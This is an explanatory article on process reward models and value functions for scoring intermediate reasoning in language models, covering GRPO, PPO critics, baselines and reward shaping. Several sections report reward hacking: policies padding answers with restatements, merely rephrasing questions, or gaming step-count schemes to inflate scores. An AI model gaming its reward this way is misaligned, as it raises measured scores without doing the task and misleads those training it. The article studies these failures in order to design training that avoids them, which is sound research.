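# Process reward models and value functions for scoring intermediate reasoning in language models

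## How language models are trained on their own reasoning

Process reward models and value functions are trained to score a language model's unfinished reasoning. A process reward model grades each step of a solution, such as a line of a calculation. A value function predicts, from any point in a solution, how likely the final answer is to be correct. Researchers use both because the usual way of training a model to reason gives only one grade, for the final answer, however long the reasoning.

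A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then put it through further stages called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three of these stages: fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, training on human preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last of these, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and each round of training makes the successful attempts more likely. This turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. According to *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* (Raschka, 2026), almost all current language models were reasoning models or offered a reasoning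 mode by October 2026.

### Text generation as a chain of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent passes through a series of states and chooses an action in each. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing credit within long attempts, describes text generation in these terms. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token gives the next state, and this repeats until the model stops. The policy gives a probability to each possible next token in each state. The language model is the policy, and training changes it by changing the model's parameters. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, sampled from the policy token by token.

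By convention, an action is either a single token or a whole step of reasoning, such as a line or a paragraph. In both cases, as long as the model works alone, the next state is the old text plus the new action. An agent that browses the web or runs code also receives text from outside, which may differ on a second try. With pure reasoning, a researcher can copy an unfinished attempt and have the policy complete it many times. Several methods in later sections estimate a step's value this way.

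The chain of thought is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. Users of earlier models elicited it by including worked examples or a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" in the prompt. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that reinforcement learning could produce long chains of thought without first training the model to imitate worked solutions. Its experimental model R1-Zero learned to write hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem, including checks of its own work and changes of approach. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

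The example from here on is the question "How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5?" Suppose the policy produces this rollout.

1. There are 33 multiples of 3.
2. There are 20 multiples of 5.
3. So the answer is 33 + 20 = 53.
4. But that counts the 6 multiples of 15 twice, so the answer is 53 − 6 = 47.

The final answer, 47, is correct. Step 3 is false, and step 4 repairs it.

### Rewards that a program can check

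An outcome reward scores only the finished attempt, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. On mathematics problems, R1-Zero had to put its answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. On programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek-AI also rewarded the model for laying out its response in the required form. It deliberately used no trained grader for reasoning tasks, partly because of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its measured score without doing the task better.

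The rollout above earns a reward of 1. The check doesn't cover step 3, and a lucky guess of 47 would have earned the same reward. An outcome reward therefore reliably measures whether the final answer is correct, but not the quality of any particular step.

### The policy gradient

Training needs some way to get from that verdict to a change in the model's parameters. The reward offers no slope to follow, since a given text is right or wrong whatever the parameters are. What does vary smoothly with the parameters is the probability that the policy produces the text. Policy gradient methods work on this probability. They sample rollouts, see how each turned out, and shift the parameters so that the tokens in good rollouts become more likely and those in bad rollouts less so:

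$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the policy's probability of token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. The expectation is over problems and rollouts. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, reads the expression inside the sum as the product of the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely and a number $\Psi_t$ that measures how good the result was. The update raises the token's probability if $\Psi_t$ is positive and lowers it if $\Psi_t$ is negative, and the size of $\Psi_t$ sets the strength of the update.

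In the oldest version of the method, REINFORCE, $\Psi_t$ is the reward that arrives after token $t$. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives the derivation. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token, and the reward multiplies every term. Rewards that came before a given token can drop out of that token's term, because the token could not have influenced them. An outcome reward comes only at the end, after every token, so nothing drops out and every term is multiplied by the full reward.

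This is the root of the credit assignment problem, which is how to work out which parts of a long attempt caused its success or failure. The problem gets harder as attempts get longer, because an outcome reward gives only one number per attempt regardless of length. Zhang puts typical attempts at about 500 tokens for grade-school word problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics, with DeepSeek-R1 averaging around 23,000 on the 2025 AIME. Agents that use tools over many turns routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

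### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A raw reward of 1 or 0 is a poor choice for $\Psi_t$ because it reinforces every success equally and ignores every failure. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected result. This reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update, as long as the baseline does not depend on which token the policy picks. The average direction stays the same because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, which makes the baseline's contribution average to zero. The difference between the reward and the baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse the expected result is after an action than after the policy's average action at that point.

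Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from other attempts at the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method, and R1-Zero's training used it. For each problem the policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

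that is, the rollout's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The complete method also limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the policy solves the divisibility problem 70% of the time, and seven of the ten rollouts in a group are correct. The mean reward is 0.70. Before normalization, each correct rollout scores 1 − 0.70 = +0.30 and each wrong one scores 0 − 0.70 = −0.70. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.46, gives roughly +0.65 and −1.53. Because failures are rarer here, each failure changes the policy more than each success does.

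Normalization has a larger effect when nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. If nine of the ten rollouts are correct, the one failure scores −0.90 before division and −3.0 after it. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of the open model OLMo 3 omitted the division to avoid inflating the advantages on questions that are too easy or too hard. When every rollout in a group succeeds, or every one fails, all advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. With groups of 16, the size used to train R1-Zero, a problem that the policy solves 95% of the time produces an all-correct group in about 44% of cases. OLMo 3's developers filtered out zero-advantage groups and sampled replacements.

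The advantage $A_i$ belongs to a whole rollout, but the policy gradient needs a value for each token. GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in the rollout the same $A_i$. In the example, each token of all four steps gets +0.30 before normalization, so the update makes the false total of 53 more likely by the same weight as the two correct counts and the correction. If another rollout in the group goes through steps 1 to 3 and stops at 53, all its tokens get −0.70, including the ones that correctly count 33 multiples of 3. *DRACO* (2026), which proposes a way of reallocating credit between steps, describes applying a single multiplier to every decision in a long attempt as the defining limitation of GRPO's advantage.

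This blunt rule works, as R1-Zero's results show, because the weights are averaged over many rollouts. A token that leads to success in exactly 70% of the attempts containing it receives an average weight of 0.7 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.70, which is zero. If attempts in which the model writes 53 succeed less often than that, the average weight on those tokens is negative, even though it was positive in the particular rollout above. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves more generally that, although GRPO does not measure what each token contributed, its update in expectation points in the same direction as one that used each token's true contribution, up to a scaling factor for each problem.

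The proof assumes very large groups and ignores the limits on update size. Real groups are small, and attempts have grown far longer since GRPO first appeared. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question with at most 1,024 tokens each, while R1-Zero's training sampled 16 and in its later phase allowed up to 65,536 tokens. Uniform credit is right on average, but how many rollouts are needed to average out the noise remains an open question. Zhang argues that the noise is manageable in mathematical reasoning because only a few tokens are critical decisions, but overwhelming for agents, where one wrong tool call in the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it. He roughly calculates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse in a 100-turn attempt than in a single-turn one. This estimate comes from a simple scaling argument, so it indicates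 the trend better than the exact size of the effect.

GRPO simplifies an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Unlike GRPO, PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from each point in a rollout. PPO uses those predictions to compute a separate advantage for each token, so credit can vary within the rollout.

### Two uses for an intermediate score

Training can use a score for unfinished reasoning to adjust the credit that all tokens in a rollout would otherwise share equally. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) writes the weight on token $h$ of rollout $g$ as $A_g + w_{g,h}$, where $w_{g,h}$ is positive for steps that seem to raise the chance of success and negative for steps that seem to lower it. In the running example, a good score would raise the weight on the tokens of step 4 and lower it on those of step 3, even though the whole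 rollout counts as a success. If the scores are accurate, the policy could learn from fewer attempts. If they are systematically wrong, training will build the error into the policy, because the policy adapts to whatever the score rewards.

The same score can also help choose among attempts after training, when the model is in use and no answer key is available. *What is RLVR?*, Kyars's textbook on verifiable rewards, covers the two uses in separate chapters. The simplest way to choose is majority voting, which needs no learned score. It samples several solutions and takes the most common final answer. Majority voting raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%. On the divisibility problem, a vote would nearly always choose 47 because most attempts reach that answer. Voting fails on problems where the policy makes the same mistake more often than it finds the right answer.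 A scoring model can do better on those problems by ranking the N sampled solutions and keeping the best one, a procedure known as best-of-N. A score for unfinished work can also be used to direct computation away from an attempt that is going badly. The policy stays fixed in all these methods, so it can't adapt to the score's mistakes, but drawing more samples makes it more likely that those mistakes affect which solution is chosen.

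## What a score for an unfinished solution can measure

Step 3 of the example, "So the answer is 33 + 20 = 53", is false. A policy that often checks its own work may still reach 47 from there, though less often than it would have from the end of step 2. A score could measure whether the step is correct, how likely the attempt is to succeed from this point, or whether the step raised or lowered that likelihood. Researchers have called models that predict any of these "process reward models", so results from different papers are hard to compare without checking what each model learned to predict.

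### Step correctness

Whether a step is correct depends only on the text. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) represent correctness with a label $c_t$, which equals 1 if step $t$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Their model estimates the probability that $c_t = 1$ from the problem and the steps so far. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its result is factually false or does not validly follow from the steps it rests on, and step 3 is wrong in both ways.

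Human labellers have used a slightly richer scale that records some information about progress as well as correctness. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels on the steps of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was reasonable, correct and easy to verify, positive if it also moved the solution forward, and negative otherwise. When Lightman and colleagues scored whole solutions, they counted neutral steps as positive, which removed the progress requirement.

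Their labellers stopped at the first negative step. Gadetsky and colleagues also use only the position of the first error, because what counts as correct can become ambiguous after it. For example, if the policy follows step 3 with "So 53% of the integers qualify," the inference is valid but its premise is false.

Stopping there loses little if the policy never revisits its work, but reasoning models often do. In the example, step 4 would get no label. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) adds two rules for later steps: a step that builds on a mistake is also wrong, and a step that corrects it or starts a sound new approach is correct. The percentage claim then gets 0 and step 4 gets 1. For whole solutions, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* judges only the derivation that remains after retracted content is removed, so the example passes once step 3 is removed.

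The convention matters in practice. Yang and colleagues tested three open process reward models on solutions with correct final answers. The models accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the error-free solutions, but 88%, 59% and 27% of those that contained a mistake and its correction.

### Value, action value and advantage

The likelihood of success depends on what happens next, so its definition has to name the policy $\pi$ that will continue the attempt. With $R$ as the final reward,

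$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s, a], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected reward when the policy $\pi$ continues from the text $s$. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability that the final answer will be correct. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected reward when the next action after $s$ is $a$ and $\pi$ continues from there. The advantage is $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$.

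For a model working alone, these definitions simplify, as Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) set out in *VinePPO*. Because each action leads to exactly one next state and the reward comes only at the end, the action value of a step is the value of the text that includes it, and

$$A^\pi(s_t,a_t) = V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

for every action except the last, where the final reward replaces the next value. In other words, a step's advantage is the change it makes to the probability of success.

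Here are illustrative values for the running example.

| Part of the attempt | Correct? | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: 33 multiples of 3 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| Step 2: 20 multiples of 5 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| Step 3: the answer is 53 | No | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Step 4: the answer is 47 | Yes | 0.45 | 0.95 | +0.50 |
| Ending the attempt | n/a | 0.95 | 1 (final reward) | +0.05 |

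The value after step 4 is below 1 because the policy could still change its mind or put the answer in the wrong format.

The advantages add up to 0.30, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, leaving the final reward minus the starting value, 1 − 0.70. GRPO gave every token of the rollout this same 0.30 before normalization. Its baseline for every token is the group mean, which estimates only the value of the starting point. Advantages computed from intermediate values instead divide the 0.30 among the steps.

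In the rollout that stops at 53, the first three advantages are the same and stopping has an advantage of −0.45, for a total of −0.70. Correctly counting 33 multiples of 3 has an advantage of +0.05 in both rollouts, whereas GRPO gave it +0.30 in one and −0.70 in the other.

At any given point, the policy's advantages average to zero over the actions it might take. Suppose that after step 3 the policy can only correct its mistake in step 4, which brings the value to 0.95, or stop, which brings it to 0. A value of 0.45 after step 3 then means that the policy writes the correction about 47% of the time, because 0.47 × 0.95 is about 0.45. The value after a mistake already includes the chance that the policy will repair it.

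A step may have a high action value mainly because the position before it was already good. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) compare a step that lowers one attempt's value from 0.60 to 0.55 with a step that raises another's from 0.30 to 0.50. The first step has the higher action value, 0.55 against 0.50, but its advantage, the change in value, is −0.05, compared with +0.20 for the second.

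Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated advantages in real solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, by repeatedly completing partial solutions. Most steps had small advantages, meaning they barely changed the chance of success. In one solution they show, a single step supplied the key insight, and the model always succeeded after it.

### Where the measures disagree

Suppose the policy begins with "The range from 1 to 100 contains 100 integers." This step is true but useless, so its correctness is 1, the value stays at 0.70 and the advantage is 0. A system that used the action value as a reward would give this step a reward of 0.70. Setlur and colleagues saw an extreme form of this problem when policies trained on a strong solver's action values learned to do nothing but rephrase the question.

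A wrong step that the policy later repairs, like step 3, should get a correctness of 0, a value of 0.45 and an advantage of −0.35. The repair changes none of these scores. The value averages over everything the policy might have done next, so one lucky continuation shouldn't raise it. Step 4 gets the credit for the recovery. Together, the mistake and its repair earn +0.15, the same as the policy would have earned by going straight from 0.80 to 0.95, so it gains nothing by making mistakes in order to fix them.

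An attempt can reach the right answer without correcting an earlier error. For example, the policy might write "There are 32 multiples of 3" and then use the correct count, 33, in its sum. The false step has a correctness of 0. But if the policy nearly always uses the correct count after such a slip, the step hardly lowers the value, and its advantage is close to 0.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often an error in one step leads to a wrong answer. They took solutions that the open model Gemma-2-9B had got right, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Of 21,238 continuations, 27.8% carried the error through to a wrong answer, 26.9% explicitly corrected it and 45.3% bypassed it without acknowledging it. The split between correction and bypass depended heavily on the instructions given to the model that judged the continuations,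 but the share of wrong answers did not.

These results can be read as average values after a false step. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 3.9% of continuations ended in a wrong answer, which implies a value of about 0.96. On the harder tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, 40.9% did, which implies a value of about 0.59. Both estimates are probably too high for ordinary mistakes, because the experiment used only problems the model had already solved and errors it had not made itself. But models do also reach right answers despite their own errors. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team had people check solutions with correct answers and found flawed reasoning in a substantial share, especially on harder problems.

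A sound step can also lower the value if it leads a weak model into a calculation it often gets wrong. Suppose the model writes "List the integers divisible by neither 3 nor 5, count them and subtract from 100." The plan is valid, but the list has 53 entries and the model tends to skip or repeat some. The step's correctness is 1, while the value might fall from 0.70 to 0.30, an advantage of −0.40.

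Whether that low score is a mistake depends on what the score is for. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, want to identify valid reasoning, so they count a low score for a correct step as a false negative. Setlur and colleagues want the policy to reach more correct answers. They argue that a process reward should measure progress, because the policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. For their purpose, the score of −0.40 is useful because it indicates that this model should avoid the plan.

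Correctness and value do agree under some conditions. Li and Li (2025), in *Process Reward Model with Q-value Rankings*, consider an ideal policy that is more likely to continue correctly than wrongly from a correct state, and more likely to reach the answer from a correct state than from a wrong one. They prove that each further correct step then has a higher action value than the last, each further wrong step has a lower one, and the starting value lies between the two groups. The running example fits this order, with values of 0.45 for the wrong step, 0.70 at the start, and 0.75, 0.80 and 0.95 for the correct steps. The listing plan does not fit, because it is correct but has a lower value than the start. The theorem assumes an ideal policy, and the model that continues a real attempt may be very different from one.

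### How value depends on the policy

The listing plan is equally valid whichever model carries it out, but its value depends on the model. After the same sentence, a strong model that never loses its place might have a value of 0.98, compared with 0.30 for the weak model. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *$V_0$*, account for this dependence in a model that predicts a policy's success on a problem before any reasoning. Its input includes a record of how the policy did on earlier problems, so the same problem can get a different value for each policy.

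Advantages depend on the policy too. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with the equations $4x + 3y = 25$ and $7x + 6y = 49$, whose solution is $x = 1$, $y = 7$. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second is a sound step that gives $x$ immediately. Claiming that the equations imply $10x + 9y = 25$ is an error. A very capable solver recovers from the error and succeeds after either step, so both steps have an advantage of 0. A moderately capable solver succeeds only after the sound step, which therefore has the higher advantage. A weak solver fails after both, so its advantages don't distinguish the steps either.

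Yang and colleagues measured this dependence on a larger scale by using two models to label the steps of 1,000 solutions according to whether sampled completions reached the right answer. The labels matched on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, but whether a step is labeled correct should not depend on which model completes the solution.

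Judging correctness therefore requires only the problem and the text, but estimating value also requires knowing which model will continue the solution. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Bringing Value Models Back* that even GPT-5 estimated values poorly without enough information about the model it was judging. The correct value also changes during training. If the policy learns to double-check its sums, the value after step 3 might rise from 0.45 to 0.80 even though the text stays the same.

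### Why the names mislead

Zhang and colleagues at Qwen distinguish process reward models, which should evaluate the current step, from value models, which should predict whether the rest of the solution will succeed. But many process reward models are trained on Monte Carlo labels, which estimate value by measuring how often completions sampled from a step reach the right answer. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SCAN* that a process reward model trained this way estimates only the potential of the model that generated the completions to reach the answer.

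Some developers turn the success rate into a yes-or-no label, which looks more like a judgment of correctness. A common rule labels a step correct if at least one of eight completions succeeds, so a step with value $V$ is labelled correct with probability $1 - (1 - V)^8$. Step 3, with a value of 0.45, would be labelled correct about 99% of the time even though it is false. A sound step from which a weak model succeeds only 5% of the time would be labelled wrong about 66% of the time. The label still depends on the completing model's ability, but it switches between two values instead of changing gradually.

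Ding and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared Monte Carlo labels with human ones. Monte Carlo labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on questions the completing model rarely solved. For a stronger model that was good at correcting itself, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on questions that model usually solved.

The distinction also affects how to combine step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, their product is a reasonable score for the whole solution. Multiplying values, however, counts the same risks repeatedly, so the product of the values after steps 1 to 4 is about 0.26 even though the chance of success after step 4 is 0.95. In the Qwen experiments, the last score worked better than the product or the minimum for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse for models trained on labels from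 people or from a language model acting as judge.

A Monte Carlo process reward model still differs from the critic used in PPO. It learns the values of the model that sampled the completions for its labels, and usually stays fixed after training. A critic keeps training alongside the policy to track the policy's changing values. One network can also learn correctness and value separately. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) labels each step with both a correctness verdict from the language model DeepSeek-V3 and the share of sampled completions that succeed.

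### Scoring tokens or steps

Values and advantages can both be computed for a token, a segment or a whole response, as Shan and colleagues note. The size of the unit therefore doesn't distinguish process reward models from critics, although process reward models usually score steps and critics usually score tokens. A step's advantage is the sum of its tokens' advantages. In step 3, most of the −0.35 might come from the plus sign, the token that commits the solution to adding the two counts.

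Correctness is harder to assign to a fragment of a solution than probability of success. "So the answer is 33 +" is neither true nor false because it makes no complete claim, but the policy has some probability of success from there.

Even an outcome reward model can estimate a value at each token. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict, at every token, whether the whole solution would be correct, although they used only the prediction at the final token. Partway through a solution, the best possible prediction is the fraction of continuations from that point that succeed, which is the partial solution's value for the model that generates the continuations. Kazemnejad and colleagues instead estimated one advantage per step and assigned it to every token in the step to save computation.

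## Adding a step score to the reward versus subtracting it as a baseline

Training can add a score for unfinished reasoning to the reward or subtract it as a baseline. Developers normally add a process reward to the outcome reward, which trains the policy to increase both. They normally subtract a value estimate as a baseline, which affects how noisy the updates are but not the objective. Shan and colleagues argue that value estimates therefore resist reward hacking and tolerate an imperfect model. This is true for a pure baseline, less true when training uses value estimates in place of real outcomes, and false when the estimates become the reward.

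### How summed step scores change the goal

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, write down the usual way of adding step scores. Leaving out a penalty for drifting from a reference model, the policy maximizes

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k\right]$$

where $R$ is the outcome reward, $r_k$ is the score of step $k$, $K$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ sets how much the step scores count.

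Suppose a correct solution has five steps that each score about 0.95, for a sum of 4.75. The policy then adds ten restatements such as "So there are indeed 47 such integers." These are true, so they also score about 0.95 each, and the sum rises to 14.25 although the answer is no better. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus $\alpha$ times the sum, then at $\alpha = 1$ a fifteen-step attempt with a wrong answer and equally well-scored steps earns 14.25, while the five-step correct solution earns 5.75. Lowering $\alpha$ only raises the amount of padding needed. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the five-step solution earns 1.475, and a wrong attempt overtakes it at sixteen steps.

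The process reward model already scores the restatements accurately, so training it to judge correctness better would not remove the incentive to write them. Gao and colleagues saw a policy reach a total of 146.42 by writing steps that added nothing.

Other ways of combining step scores create different incentives. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each step the logarithm of its probability of being correct. A logarithm of a probability is never positive, so extra steps can't add reward. At a probability of 0.95, each step lowers the reward by about 0.05, so the policy gains by writing fewer steps or by merging the whole solution into one. Averaging removes the direct reward for length, but extra easy steps can still offset a bad one. Four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.20 average 0.80, and ten more steps at 0.95 raise the average to 0.90. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that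 policies split simple operations into many steps under one averaging scheme, and collapsed whole solutions into a single step under a scheme that divided rewards by the step count.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, regard summation as the main cause of reward hacking with process rewards and replace the sum with the minimum. In the last example, the minimum stays at 0.20 however many easy steps the policy adds. This stops rewards from piling up, but the policy is still maximizing the model's scores, so a wrong solution whose every step scores 0.95 earns as much as a correct one with the same scores. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly argues that, for bonuses in general, a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which attempts the policy favors.

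### Why a baseline leaves the goal unchanged

Let $b(s)$ be any number that depends only on the text so far. Its contribution to the expected policy gradient at that point is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

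The baseline $b(s)$ is the same for every action, so it factors out of the sum over actions. In each remaining term, the action's probability cancels the denominator that comes from differentiating its logarithm. The terms then add up to the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz et al., 2015) proves the general version, in which the baseline may depend on everything that came before the action. The proof does not require $b(s)$ to estimate anything accurately.

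The choice after step 3 of the running example shows the cancellation. The policy writes the correction 9 times in 19, about 47%, for an expected reward of 0.95, and otherwise stops at 53 for a reward of 0. Suppose one parameter controls the log-odds of writing the correction. The gradient of the log-probability is then 10/19 for correcting and −9/19 for stopping. Multiplying each by the expected reward minus the baseline gives these updates to the parameter:

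| Baseline | Update after correcting | Update after stopping | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (the true value) | +0.26 | +0.21 | +0.24 | 0.025 |
| 0 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.24 | 0.25 |
| 5 (absurdly high) | −2.13 | +2.37 | +0.24 | 2.25 |

With a baseline of 5, training discourages the correction every time the policy writes it. On average, training still favors the correction because it discourages stopping even more strongly. The drawback is noise. Reaching the same precision takes about 8,000 times as many samples with a baseline of 5 as with the true value, and about 100 times as many with a baseline of 0.

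A process reward depends on the action, so it does not cancel in this way. If writing another step earns 0.95 and stopping earns nothing, the difference stays in the average and favors writing. A baseline is safe because it depends only on the earlier text, so adding it would be as harmless as subtracting it. A process reward model's score for the text before a step could serve as a baseline for that step, but a value estimate for the text after the step could not, because it depends on what the policy wrote.

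The proof covers the average over fresh samples from the current policy, with the full return as the reward. PPO departs from this slightly because it makes several updates from the same rollouts and limits each one. It typically stops encouraging a token once its probability has risen by 20%, and stops discouraging it after a 20% fall (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*). The sign of the advantage determines which limit applies, and a bad baseline can flip that sign. After the first update from a batch, the baseline therefore cancels only approximately.

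### When predictions replace the outcome

PPO's $\lambda$ parameter sets how much an advantage relies on the critic's later predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage of the action after text $s_t$ is $R - V(s_t)$, the real outcome minus a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$, it is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the change in the critic's prediction, and the real outcome is used only in the last action's advantage. Using a later prediction in place of an outcome is called bootstrapping.

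Suppose the critic is right everywhere except after step 3, where it is fooled by a confident answer and predicts 0.90 instead of 0.45. The rollout that ends at 47 then gives these advantages:

| Part of the attempt | $\lambda=1$, accurate critic | $\lambda=1$, faulty critic | $\lambda=0$, accurate critic | $\lambda=0$, faulty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
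| Step 2 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Step 3 (the false total) | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.35 | +0.10 |
| Step 4 (the correction) | +0.55 | +0.10 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Ending the attempt | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the fault changes only the baseline for what comes after step 3, and the proof above covers that. At $\lambda = 0$ it changes the false step's advantage from −0.35 to +0.10. Training then encourages the mistake every time it appears, and collecting more rollouts does not correct this. Schulman and colleagues consider such bias more harmful than noise because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

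The safer setting uses the real outcome, which protects training from the critic's errors but adds the noise that critics are meant to reduce. In the first column, the false step gets +0.20 even with a perfect critic, because this attempt succeeded. It gets −0.80 in rollouts that fail, and with a 45% success rate these average to the correct −0.35. Bootstrapping from an accurate critic gives −0.35 from a single rollout.

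Intermediate values of $\lambda$ trade one problem for the other. An error in the next prediction enters the advantage with weight $1 - \lambda$, so if each step is one action, the overestimate of 0.45 shifts step 3's advantage by about 0.02 at $\lambda = 0.95$. Errors in later predictions also contribute. The real outcome has weight $\lambda$ raised to the number of actions still to come. If each action is a token, that weight is about 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end at $\lambda = 0.95$. The critic can therefore determine most of the credit in a long attempt even when $\lambda$ is close to 1.

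Schulman and colleagues found that values of $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best for simulated walking robots, while $\lambda = 0$ was too biased. If the critic were exact, no value of $\lambda$ would add bias.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Extra rewards can also be safe if they have the right form. The standard example of what can go wrong is a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to arithmetic. Each move has a reward of −1 and each move toward the goal earns a bonus of 3, so going forward and back earns +1. Repeating this enough times earns more than the reward of 100 for arriving.

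Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. They attach a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and is usually 1 for language models. The cyclist would now lose 3 points for riding back, so the round trip would cost 2. Over a whole attempt of $T$ actions the extra rewards telescope, meaning that the intermediate potentials cancel, as the intermediate values did in the sum of advantages:

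$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential of the final state is 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy can't influence its starting state, so every policy's expected return falls by the same amount and the optimal policy stays optimal. Klassen notes that the identity also holds for policies that aren't optimal, so their order doesn't change either.

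The running example shows this with $\gamma = 1$ and the true values as potentials:

| Move | Rollout ending at 47 | Rollout stopping at 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.75 − 0.70 = +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Step 2 | 0.80 − 0.75 = +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Step 3 | 0.45 − 0.80 = −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Step 4 | 0.95 − 0.45 = +0.50 | n/a |
| Ending the attempt | 0 − 0.95 = −0.95 | 0 − 0.45 = −0.45 |
| Total extra reward | −0.70 | −0.70 |
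| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 |
| Total reward | +0.30 | −0.70 |

The two rollouts differ by exactly 1, as they did without the extra rewards. A restatement that leaves the potential at 0.95 earns nothing. If a faulty model raises the potential to 0.99 after a restatement, the policy gains 0.04 but loses 0.04 more when it stops (0.99 instead of 0.95). *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that the guarantee does not depend on the potential being accurate.

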